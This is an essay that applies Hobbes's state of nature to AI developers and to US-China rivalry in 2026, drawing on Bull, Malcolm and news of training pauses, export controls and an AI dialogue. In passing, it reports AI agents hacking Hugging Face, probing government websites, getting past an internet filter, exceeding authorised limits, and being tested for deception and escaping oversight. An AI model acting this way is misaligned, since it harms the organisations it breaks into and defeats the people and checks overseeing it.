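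Federal law in the United States is mostly silent on how fast a company may develop AI. The Trump administration has largely left the industry alone, citing the need to beat China. The Indian Express reports that when the president met AI executives on 29 September 2026, they signed a voluntary pledge and nobody moved towards new regulation. A few days earlier, Trump had written that he would "only encourage AI", but that the Justice Department and other agencies would "rein things in if we have to", reserving the right to intervene. A developer that races under these conditions is using a freedom that its government has left it, whereas Hobbes's right of nature belongs to people who have no government to restrict them.

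Many of those who want a slower pace would answer that a government's power protects nobody if it goes unused. A developer that slows down can't be sure the government will make its rivals slow down too, so for this danger it might as well have no government. Hobbes says that people can be governed so slackly that they are already at war, held back only by fear of one another. But he was writing about subjects who dare to take up arms for an opinion, and no developer has done that. The passage supports the claim that very weak government can amount to war, but not that every gap in regulation does.

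A government may also understand too little to govern. Virkkunen told journalists in November that her officials had learned of some incidents from the press and still lacked an overall picture. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. In Washington, Ferguson argues that the logs show systems following the instructions they received, but Amodei and others fear systems that do things nobody asked for. If they are right, a regulator who always looks for the person who gave the order will miss the cases that matter most.

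Amodei's strongest complaint is that governments are slow. He compares legislators to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, and thinks governments' first steps on AI are at least a year behind the technology. The European record partly supports him. The AI Office sent its first questions three weeks after it gained the power to compel answers, but the Commission had proposed the law more than five years earlier, in April 2021. Amodei concedes that governments often have good reasons to be slow, because they can do great harm when they rush, and that a law written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real risks and burdened companies for nothing.

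Much of the law works by punishing people after they do harm. Hobbes calls reward and punishment the nerves of the state, which move each member to do its duty. A fine or a lawsuit can follow an intrusion into a company's servers, but neither could do much after a disaster as large as many signatories of the July statement fear. Rules against that danger have to act beforehand, which is why Amodei takes the Federal Aviation Administration as his model. Under his proposal, outside experts would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Aircraft makers already compete under an agency of this kind, and nobody thinks they are in a state of nature.

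The argument from unused power is therefore only partly right. The government is willing and able to enforce its rules against theft, violence and breach of contract among American developers. It also seems able to control the speed of development but has so far been unwilling, and each developer has about as much assurance about its rivals' speed as it would have with no government.

The remedy still depends on whether the sovereign is absent or merely silent. If no common power existed, the developers would have to create one, and somebody would have to take the risk of going first. Until then, stealing a rival's model would be no injustice. If the sovereign exists but has not legislated, the problem is to persuade legislators. A company can safely be the first to ask for a law binding everyone, because it gives up nothing until the law passes. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter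 AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the heads of both companies asked again on 30 November 2026 for tighter rules.

If developers are subjects under law, it is harder for them to claim that they have to race. A developer fails Hobbes's requirement to seek peace sincerely if it says it races only because nobody restrains the others, but lobbies against a bill that would restrain them all. A government also shares responsibility for the race if it could set limits and chooses not to.

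### How a state could lose the power to govern developers

A government that goes long enough without regulating the pace of AI may lose the power to do so. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes warns rulers against letting a necessary power lapse, because resuming it for the public's safety looks like an injustice, and people resist. The longer a government leaves the pace of AI to the companies, the more their investors and customers will come to treat that freedom as a right. Outsiders will also find it harder to tell whether the government is unwilling to act or no longer able to.

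Hobbes says in chapter 21 that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect them. The clearest sign that a state had lost this power would be a developer openly defying a final court order and carrying on with its business. Nothing like this has happened. Companies have answered the Commission's questions, OpenAI has promised to cooperate with the FTC, and Anthropic has fought the Pentagon only in court.

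Dependence would be harder to see, because a government might keep its full legal authority over a developer and yet be unable to do without the product. The Pentagon gave itself until 30 September 2026 to end all its dealings with Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government kept using Claude after the designation, although the appeals court considered this work limited. If officials kept postponing the deadline because the armed forces could not manage without the model, the penalty would mean little. If they instead changed course because a court ordered it, that would show that law still governs both sides.

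Regulators' ignorance would also weaken this case if it became permanent. A regulator that learns about an incident from a newspaper may be embarrassed, but it can still send the developer questions. If neither the developer nor the regulator could find out what a model had done, the duty to report incidents could not be met or enforced.

The last sign would be private force. Hobbes says in chapter 22 that a man who keeps more servants than his estate and business require is forming a faction, which is unlawful because the state protects him and he needs no private defenders. Organisations now report intrusions to the authorities. If they began to hit back with agents of their own, or to pay one developer for protection against another, and no government could stop them, the companies would be entering Hobbes's state of nature.

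## The case that states are in anarchy, and that theirs is milder

American courts can bind Anthropic and Chinese regulators can bind DeepSeek, but no authority can bind both governments. Some writers therefore apply Hobbes's state of nature to the United States and China rather than to the companies. They rely on the domestic analogy, which compares states without a world government to individuals without a state. Hobbes drew this comparison himself, but he also thought that anarchy, the absence of a common government, harms states less than it harms individuals, though advanced AI might change that.

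### Rulers as gladiators

Relations between states are a small part of Hobbes's philosophy, as the international relations scholar Hedley Bull notes in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy* (1981). The main passage is in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes offers evidence that people without a common power are at war. Even if individuals had never lived that way, he writes, rulers always have. Because they are independent, they live in constant jealousy, "in the state and posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. He mentions the forts, garrisons and guns on their frontiers, and the spies they keep in neighbouring countries.

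Hobbes then qualifies the comparison. Rulers who arm themselves also protect "the industry of their subjects", meaning productive work of any kind, so anarchy among states does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a government. A farmer near a fortified border can sow a field and expect to harvest it, because the king whose soldiers threaten the neighbours also keeps robbers away. Bull likewise notes that the sovereign powers that create anarchy between states make social life possible within them. Engineers in San Francisco and Hangzhou can work, save and raise children even though their governments distrust each other.

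Bull points out that even if all states agreed to disarm completely, each would still want forces to keep order at home, and its neighbours would have to take those forces into account. Similarly, two governments that gave up military AI would still keep models for policing, cyber defence and scientific research, and could turn many of them against each other.

Hobbes never suggests that states should submit to a common power as his individuals do, and readers have often complained about this. Bull's explanation is that people form a state partly to resist outsiders, and humanity as a whole has no outside enemy. An AI system that escaped human control might be the first such enemy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could end up ruling over states.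 Fear of this could unite governments only if they believed it was possible before it happened.

Bull also notices that Hobbes gives people no good reason to resist a world government founded on conquest, as long as the conqueror protects them. Anyone who objects to American or Chinese supremacy through AI therefore needs an argument from outside *Leviathan*.

### Why states are harder to kill than people

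Bull thinks the domestic analogy has a deeper problem than the one Hobbes admitted. Anarchy is intolerable for individuals because each can kill any other, and all are about equally vulnerable. Bull argues that states are less vulnerable than individuals, and that some states are much more vulnerable than others.

Bull draws on two later thinkers to show that states are less exposed than individuals. The Dutch philosopher Spinoza pointed out that a person has to sleep every day, often falls ill and grows old, whereas a commonwealth can set up a defence that does not depend on any one member. Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, observed that a war consists of many blows rather than a single instantaneous one, so each side has a chance to think again between them. He added that the result is never absolute because a defeated state may recover, which a murdered person cannot do.

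States also differ greatly. Great powers are safer than small ones, and islands have at times been safer than countries with land borders. Between the world wars Canada was compared to a fireproof house, while Belgium and Holland were exposed to invasion. Bull regards this inequality as a basic condition of the order that states have developed. Hoekstra argues that inequality prevents war only if it produces a stable hierarchy, which it has sometimes done among states.

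Bull then asks whether nuclear weapons have removed these differences. A nuclear war could consist of a single blow, which Clausewitz had ruled out, and could destroy a whole people along with their state. If every country acquired the weapons, the weakest could destroy the strongest, just as the weakest person can kill the strongest in Hobbes's state of nature.

Bull answered in 1981 that the spread of nuclear weapons had not made states equally vulnerable or driven them towards a world government, and might never do so. Many people thought mutual vulnerability made peace more secure. Fear of death had kept the nuclear powers in the posture of gladiators, but had also made them somewhat more restrained. Bull says they improvised "articles of peace", Hobbes's name for the laws of nature, when they agreed to limit arms and found ways to manage crises.

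His answer describes how governments had behaved until then and cannot show that deterrence will last. Rendall and colleagues think that decades without a nuclear war have made people complacent, and that deterrence is almost certain to fail in the long run. Anarchy among states may be milder in most years than anarchy among persons and still carry some risk of a far larger disaster.

### Malcolm and the "realist" Hobbes

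Textbooks on international relations often present Hobbes as an extreme realist who sees only a struggle for power between states and no place for morality. The historian Noel Malcolm rejects this picture in *What Hobbes Really Said*, published in The National Interest. He lists the usual objections to the domestic analogy, which compares states to individuals in the state of nature. States are unequal, and they have no single worst evil comparable to death, since a state can survive terrible destruction or disappear peacefully when its citizens vote to join another. The analogy would also require a world state, which Hobbes never recommended.

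The first two objections are close to Bull's, but Malcolm thinks they refute a strict parallel that Hobbes never drew. Weak states can join forces against a strong one, just as weak people can. More importantly, Hobbes used equality to explain why everyone is under constant threat without a state. Once people have a state, that threat falls, and they have much less reason to threaten foreigners.

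Bull and Malcolm agree that anarchy among states is milder, but disagree about how well Hobbes understood this. Bull thinks readers can apply everything Hobbes says about individuals without a government to states, apart from the one qualification. Malcolm thinks Hobbes's theory always distinguished persons from states. The disagreement matters for AI because, if Bull is right, a weapon that made states as easy to destroy as people are to kill would make Hobbes's argument apply to states in full. If Malcolm is right, the weapon would also have to destroy the protection that a state gives its own people.

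Bull and Malcolm also differ about how much reason can achieve. In Bull's account, two states that each seek safety through superior power have a real conflict that correcting their misunderstandings would not remove, because they cannot both be superior. Malcolm emphasizes a more hopeful side of Hobbes, who wrote that people freed from false doctrines might enjoy lasting peace. In Malcolm's reading, Hobbes also values foreign trade, approves of defensive leagues and mocks kings who love war for its own sake. He gives the sovereign a duty to secure more than his subjects' bare survival, including the "contentments of life" that they earn by lawful work.

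Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes’s International Political Thought*, argues that rough equality of power keeps states at peace, whereas Bull ties order among them to their unequal vulnerability. Jaede cites a late dialogue in which Hobbes says that mutual fear may keep nations quiet for a time, but that they will invade one another "upon every visible advantage". When neither side has such an advantage, an attack is not worth the risk. The two views are compatible if Bull means the ability to do harm and Jaede means the ability to win. These abilities can differ, since two nuclear powers can each destroy the other although neither can expect to win.

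Jaede also notes that the death of a state need not mean the death of its people, who may submit to the victor and live. Monthathip, in *International anarchy?*, goes further, arguing that the right of self-preservation belongs to persons and not to states. On this view, a ruler who increases national power in ways that put citizens' lives at greater risk makes a mistake by Hobbes's own standard. Monthathip adds that Hobbes was mainly concerned with civil and religious conflict at home, which is a reason not to expect a complete theory of foreign policy from him. Silviya Lechner likewise thinks theorists exaggerate the similarities between individuals and states.

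### Could AI bring sudden and final defeat?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) begin *Superintelligence Strategy* much as Hobbes does. They write that in a system with no central authority, states look to their own strength for safety rather than out of a wish to dominate. They fear that one state could use AI to gain a "strategic monopoly", leaving its rivals at its mercy. AI might help it find every nuclear submarine, for example, or build a missile defence that no retaliation could get through. They compare the sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

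An attack that disabled a country's power grid, communications and nuclear forces together would leave no interval between blows, removing the safeguard that Clausewitz described. Experts dispute whether AI could make such an attack possible. Even if it could, the attacker would first have to build and run the system, so the chance to reconsider would come before the war instead of during it. In that time, rivals might steal the system or, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, threaten to sabotage the project.

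AI could also make defeat harder to reverse. Jaede observes that Hobbes's conqueror needs the obedience of the defeated and so has a reason to spare them. A conqueror whose machines did most of the work and policing would need their obedience less. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government unshakable. If so, the defeated could not count on recovering later.

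Spinoza's argument assumes that a state can trust whoever defends it. A government that handed its defence to AI agents it did not fully control would lose some of the advantage a state has over a person, who must sleep. If those agents attacked the population, the victims would be people, so the distinction between the death of a state and the death of its subjects would not make the danger to them milder.

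### Would AI make states more equal?

For most countries, AI is likely to widen existing gaps in power. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a large number of capable AI agents can do the work of a skilled labour force, so a country with enough chips can turn capital into labour. Hobbes judged whether a state was large enough to be secure by comparing it with the enemy it feared. If chips can replace workers and soldiers, a small country with many chips might be stronger than a populous one, and a country with few would fall behind. The leading developers are in only two countries, and a world with two AI powers and many countries dependent on them would be even less like Hobbes's state of nature than the world Bull described.

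AI could also help the weak harm the strong. Rendall and colleagues report warnings that it may allow small states or non-state groups to invent new biological weapons. If many of them could kill millions of people in a great power, its size would no longer protect it. States would then be equal in the way that matters to Hobbes, even if they remained unequal in wealth and military strength.

Jaede's argument for peace through equality works only if each side can see that it has no great advantage, but the United States and China have difficulty knowing who is ahead. Officials can count missiles and aircraft, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that present tests of its abilities are imprecise. If neither government can judge the balance of power, each might enter a war expecting to win. AI could therefore make war more likely even if that balance stayed the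 same.

### Would rulers still protect their subjects' work?

Hobbes's claim that anarchy is milder among states holds only as long as rulers uphold their subjects' industry. The guns he describes on states' frontiers threaten foreigners and protect the people behind them, but a race to build dangerous AI may threaten both groups. Hendrycks and colleagues, recalling the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", fear that officials might risk losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. A government that did so knowingly would be risking the lives it exists to protect.

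Monthathip's reading gives subjects a reason to call this a mistake but no way to stop it, because Hobbes makes the sovereign the judge of what defence requires. Officials also disagree about how large the risk is, so a government may take it without believing it is gambling. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump calling superintelligence "almost completely good" and saying that "we have to be careful". He also opposed any "globalist regulation" of it.

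AI could also weaken a ruler's interest in his subjects' work. In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that a monarch cannot be rich or secure while his people are poor or weak, because his wealth and power come from theirs. If machines did most of the producing and fighting, a government might be rich and well armed even though many of its people had no work. It would still have the duty Malcolm emphasises, to provide for their safety and contentment, but less self-interested reason to fulfil it.

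A government could still share what the machines produced, and many people might live better than they do now. Voters can also remove a government that neglects them, a protection that Hobbes did not rely on. For now, both governments depend on their citizens for taxes and soldiers.

### Chips and spies

The United States limits chip sales to China through export controls. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was the most advanced that China could buy under licence. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened the limits. The new steps also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese organisations can rent computing power.

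The controls may also be helping China's own chip industry. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while China tried to build its own chips, and he thought China was probably many years behind. He was defending the policy, so there is reason for some caution about his estimate. If he is right, the controls give the United States more time, but it will have less influence over Chinese developers once they no longer need American chips.

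Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are in an all-out race. They say China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public. They also see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. The United States, for instance, has repeatedly loosened its chip export rules, including to allow sales of the H200. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that it is almost entirely people linked to the United States who have constructed and promoted the story that China is racing for lasting dominance.

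If he is right, the rivalry rests partly on a mistake, and better information could reduce it. Bull thinks Hobbes leaves out this possibility. But a mistaken fear can give the other side real grounds for fear. Officials in Beijing can see that the United States wants to keep China's computing power below its own, whether or not they believe in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues accept that talk of a race could push China into one, and they were writing in October, before the Commerce Department tightened the rules.

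Espionage continues alongside trade and diplomacy, much as it did among Hobbes's kings. In November, Bessent faced questions about spying allegations involving a former chief executive of Nvidia and a Chinese national. He said the matter did not come up when Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. He also called some Chinese AI models dangerous and said people were using them in cyberattacks. These are one side's claims, and the spying allegations are unproven.

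### The AI dialogue

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to talk about the dangers of AI. The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name comes from the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The agreement also provides for an incident channel (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

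In November, Bessent said that the work had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA reports that the military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and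 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The understanding is a very weak article of peace. An officer who approves whatever a machine proposes still counts as involved, at least formally. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies. He thinks commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve some decisions for humans. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

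The incident channel has a firmer basis in common interest. Malcolm quotes Hobbes's advice that neighbouring princes, instead of supporting one another's rebels, should first "make a league against rebellion", since rebellion threatens them all. AI agents that escape control similarly threaten both governments. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. They note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so without trusting the Soviet government or ending the arms race.

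### Companies as instruments of the rivalry

The distinction between states in anarchy and companies under law becomes less clear when governments use companies against each other. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American AI labs to keep their technological lead. On this view, a lab's commercial success serves national defence. Nvidia needs a licence to sell to Chinese customers because the United States treats those sales as a matter of national power. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a government with foreign rivals may object to limits a company places on its product.

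Companies also influence governments. Rendall and colleagues say that the technology industry does much of the lobbying behind the story of a race with China. They quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A company that persuades its government that there is such a race may get lighter regulation at home and obstacles for its foreign competitors. Its executives may believe what they say, but they also profit from saying it.

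Anarchy between states can weaken the law inside them. American law does not regulate the pace of AI development, partly because the Trump administration wants to beat China. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in a state of nature with each other, but their government keeps the rules they compete under loose because it believes it is in one with China.

A dispute between companies in different countries can also become a dispute between their governments. If a Chinese company stole an American developer's model, the developer could sue in an American court, but that court could not itself enforce its ruling in China. The developer would have to ask its government for help, and the government might respond with sanctions or new chip controls. Hobbes's kings also dealt with one another on their subjects' behalf, and governments have more to dispute when their companies own strategically important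 technology.

### Evidence that would close the gap between states and persons

AI would remove the main difference between states and persons if it let one country disable another's nuclear forces and essential services in a single operation, leaving it no way to recover. Governments would keep such a capability secret, so outsiders might have to infer its existence from the behavior of potential target countries. Those countries might let commanders launch nuclear weapons with less delay, or hand the decision to machines so that an attack on their leaders could not prevent a response. Either step would suggest that they no longer expected to survive a first strike, though they could be wrong.

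If small states or private groups repeatedly used AI to cause mass deaths in great powers, and the great powers could not prevent it, that would be evidence that a state's vulnerability no longer depended on its size. A single attack would not show that every state was equally exposed.

Hobbes's qualification concerns ordinary life inside each country. It would no longer hold if people stopped building, investing and planning because they expected foreign AI systems to destroy what they made, or if a government went ahead with a system that its own experts thought likely to kill its citizens. Unemployment alone would not be enough, because people without work who had food, safety and a government that answered to them would not be living in the misery Hobbes described.

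The incident channel will be tested again the next time a dangerous AI system crosses from one country into the other. A prompt warning would suggest that the two governments can still recognise a common danger. If one government hid the incident for fear that the other would exploit it, the channel would have failed.

Chinese buyers have ordered few H200 chips, which is modest evidence that China's government does not expect the side with more compute to win a final victory within a few years. A government that expected this would probably take every chip it could get. China's leaders may have other reasons to hold back, such as not wanting to depend on a rival for supplies, but they appear to think they have time to build their own chips.

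## The case from cooperation and restraint among rivals

In Hobbes's state of nature, a person who holds back while others do not becomes their prey. Developers see their own situation in much the same way. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, they believe that any lab or country that slows down alone risks defeat. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down more than once in 2026, without any agreement that the other would do the same, and both are still among the leaders. They also work with each other and with other rivals on safety. If developers can slow down alone and cooperate with rivals and still survive, their situation may be much less dangerous than the one Hobbes described.

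Cooperation is easier for Hobbes to explain than restraint. Everyone who cooperates usually gains something at once, and he expected even people at war to form alliances. A developer that holds back alone gives something up and has to hope its rivals will not use the time to overtake it.

### Warnings, tests and technical standards

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that works on the safety of the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, all six signed an agreement to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If one member discovers a way to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, it can warn the others before criminals try the same trick on their models.

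A developer gives up little by sending such a warning, because it does not reveal how to build a better model. Every member also has reason to prevent a disaster that would bring new rules for them all. Two of Hobbes's farmers might likewise tell each other about a band of robbers and still lock their doors against each other at night. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer belonged to the Forum when its members signed the agreement, so the Forum could be an alliance within a wider conflict.

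In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Each company relaxed some of its models' usual filters so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to escape human oversight. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for factual errors, deception, and resistance to users who try to get around the rules.

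Both companies published their results on 27 August 2025, and neither came out clearly ahead. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better on most of the tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do harm. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, and as a result made fewer errors than OpenAI's models, which answered more questions.

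The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models are harder to reconcile with a war of all against all. Each company let its closest competitor look for weaknesses and publish them, and Anthropic reported that a rival's model had done better than its own. But the risk was small, because customers could already use every model in the exercise. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking terms that forbid customers to use the model to build competing products. Anthropic said that safety testing could continue, so the two companies could evidently trust each other on that subject while competing hard on the rest.

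Rivals also share technical standards. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common method for connecting models to outside software and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. Companies can adopt a standard like this with little trust in one another, since each company's products become more useful as soon as it does so.

Safety standards have developed more slowly. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* proposes that frontier labs agree on shared safety principles and on ways to reduce the pressure to race. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI said it was still making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company suggests setting limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and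 promises to publish its own progress. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). More than three years after the Forum began, its members exchange warnings but cannot reliably tell whether the others are holding back.

### Finished models that developers withheld

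Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, its most capable at the time, in February 2026, but did not make them generally available until June. Before then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei's explanation that the company was waiting for stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

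This four-month episode is the longest of the year's episodes of known length, and it did not ruin Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in November in the largest public offering on record. Amodei himself estimated the lost lead, while defending his company against a critic. Nobody knows how close GLM-5.3 would have come if Mythos had gone on sale in February.

On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned a public release in October, and that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI therefore lost at least its planned launch date. But a model that goes beyond its instructions can damage customers' systems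 and bring lawsuits, and a careful manufacturer in any industry would hold back a product with such a fault.

A developer that withholds a finished model gives up sales and perhaps some users, but its engineers can still use the model to write software and help build the next one. Such internal use matters a great deal at Anthropic, which disclosed in June that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the company's own code. If developers are competing mainly to automate research, a company can keep a model from the public for months without falling far behind, and Hobbes would not count that as disarming.

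### Pauses after the summer's incidents

OpenAI paused training over safety for the first time in the summer of 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two main reasons. The company's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level on its own scale for cyberattacks.

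OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, as it wrote in *Path to Astra*. Smaller training runs continued in the meantime. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, so the pause did not keep the model off the market for long.

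OpenAI wrote that the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either. It estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the running models it monitors. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved engineers to security.

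At first Anthropic appeared to be carrying on while OpenAI stopped. On 14 August it said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the difference might put the two companies on separate release schedules as both prepared to sell shares. At the end of August, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had held back too, stopping outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, pausing its riskier training environments. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) connects this pause with two incidents the company had reported in late July.

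OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses probably overlapped, but for most of August only OpenAI's was public. Axios had already reported Altman's remark that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training, but Anthropic did not disclose its pause until the end of the month. Until then, OpenAI had no public sign that its closest rival was also holding back. Hobbes's problem of assurance can evidently persist even when both sides show restraint.

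OpenAI's September pause covered more of its work. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press connected the pause with earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. On 30 November it said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", but no published figure supports this.

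All of these pauses followed events that embarrassed the companies and could have made them liable for damage. A developer whose agents break into other organisations has good reason to stop them even if it cares only about itself. People in Hobbes's state of nature would also deal with a danger to themselves before returning to their conflict with others.

Fear of the law may also have contributed to the pauses, since the FTC had begun its investigation before July. If so, the pauses count against the comparison for a different reason, because a developer that holds back for fear of punishment by a court is living under a common power. Its restraint then supports the legal objection but adds little to it.

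OpenAI's conduct in September fits badly with the claim that no company can slow down alone. Earlier that month, Altman told his staff that OpenAI might pace its work, perhaps together with other labs, but that some of them might not agree, according to Ghaffary and Metz's *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) quotes him as writing on 14 September that no competitive pressure among Americans could justify recklessness, and that companies should first do what they can by themselves. He also wrote that pacing does not mean stopping. About ten days later, OpenAI paused its most capable models without waiting for the other labs.

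### A delay without an incident

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no security incident had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wants the company to meet a higher safety standard and will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.

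Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. The wait delays this research, which withholding release alone would not do, but two weeks is a short time.

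Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the six weeks to transfer more than 100 employees to alignment, security and monitoring, in addition to dozens who had already moved. It has also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal. Some of this would help Anthropic in a race as much as it would help the public, so using the six weeks this way does not amount to making peace with its rivals.

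Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the delay could use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. METR, a non-profit that studied Anthropic from the inside, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so each week of delay may now mean more lost progress than it used to. The real loss is probably smaller, since UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Amodei accepts that this will make up for part of it.

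Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* warns against reading much into the rise, because a large stock index was adding the company that day and funds that track the index had to buy its shares. The news was also partly old, since Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had disclosed a delay of more than a month. In the prospectus, the company also told investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

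Tech Trenches raises a more serious doubt about whether outsiders can verify the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November or will see training begin, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Meanwhile, it kept selling new products, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two further models on 9 November. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus is legally risky. The best outside evidence for the delay therefore depends on securities law, which would not exist in a state of nature.

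### Restraint that Hobbes could explain

Asking what a developer gave up, for how long, and what its rivals were doing meanwhile is more useful than arguing about whether it was sincere. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, thinks that the September calls to slow down mix honest worry with self-interest, and that people's accounts of their own motives are unreliable anyway.

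The same company can look restrained or aggressive depending on which decisions one counts. In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed Anthropic decisions that seemed to speed up the race, including $500 billion in computing deals and a new safety policy. The policy dropped the company's earlier commitment to slow down or stop alone if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially, including delaying Mythos, adopting strict safeguards against biological weapons and refusing to sell to companies controlled from China. He called the computing deals ordinary business and said the safety policy had needed more flexibility.

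Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these choices had serious downsides, but believes that other considerations forced the company into several of them. The change in the safety policy matters most here, because a company that holds back for weeks but will not promise to stop for longer than its rivals allow is behaving much as Hobbes would expect.

Hobbes can explain a good deal of restraint, since he expects prudent people to hold back when it is safe and would not count a few quiet weeks as peace. The comparison with AI developers is harder to defend. A developer that can safely stop its most important work for six weeks, or keep its best model off the market for four months, has a margin of safety that people in the state of nature lack. A farmer there who left his fields unguarded for that long might lose them.

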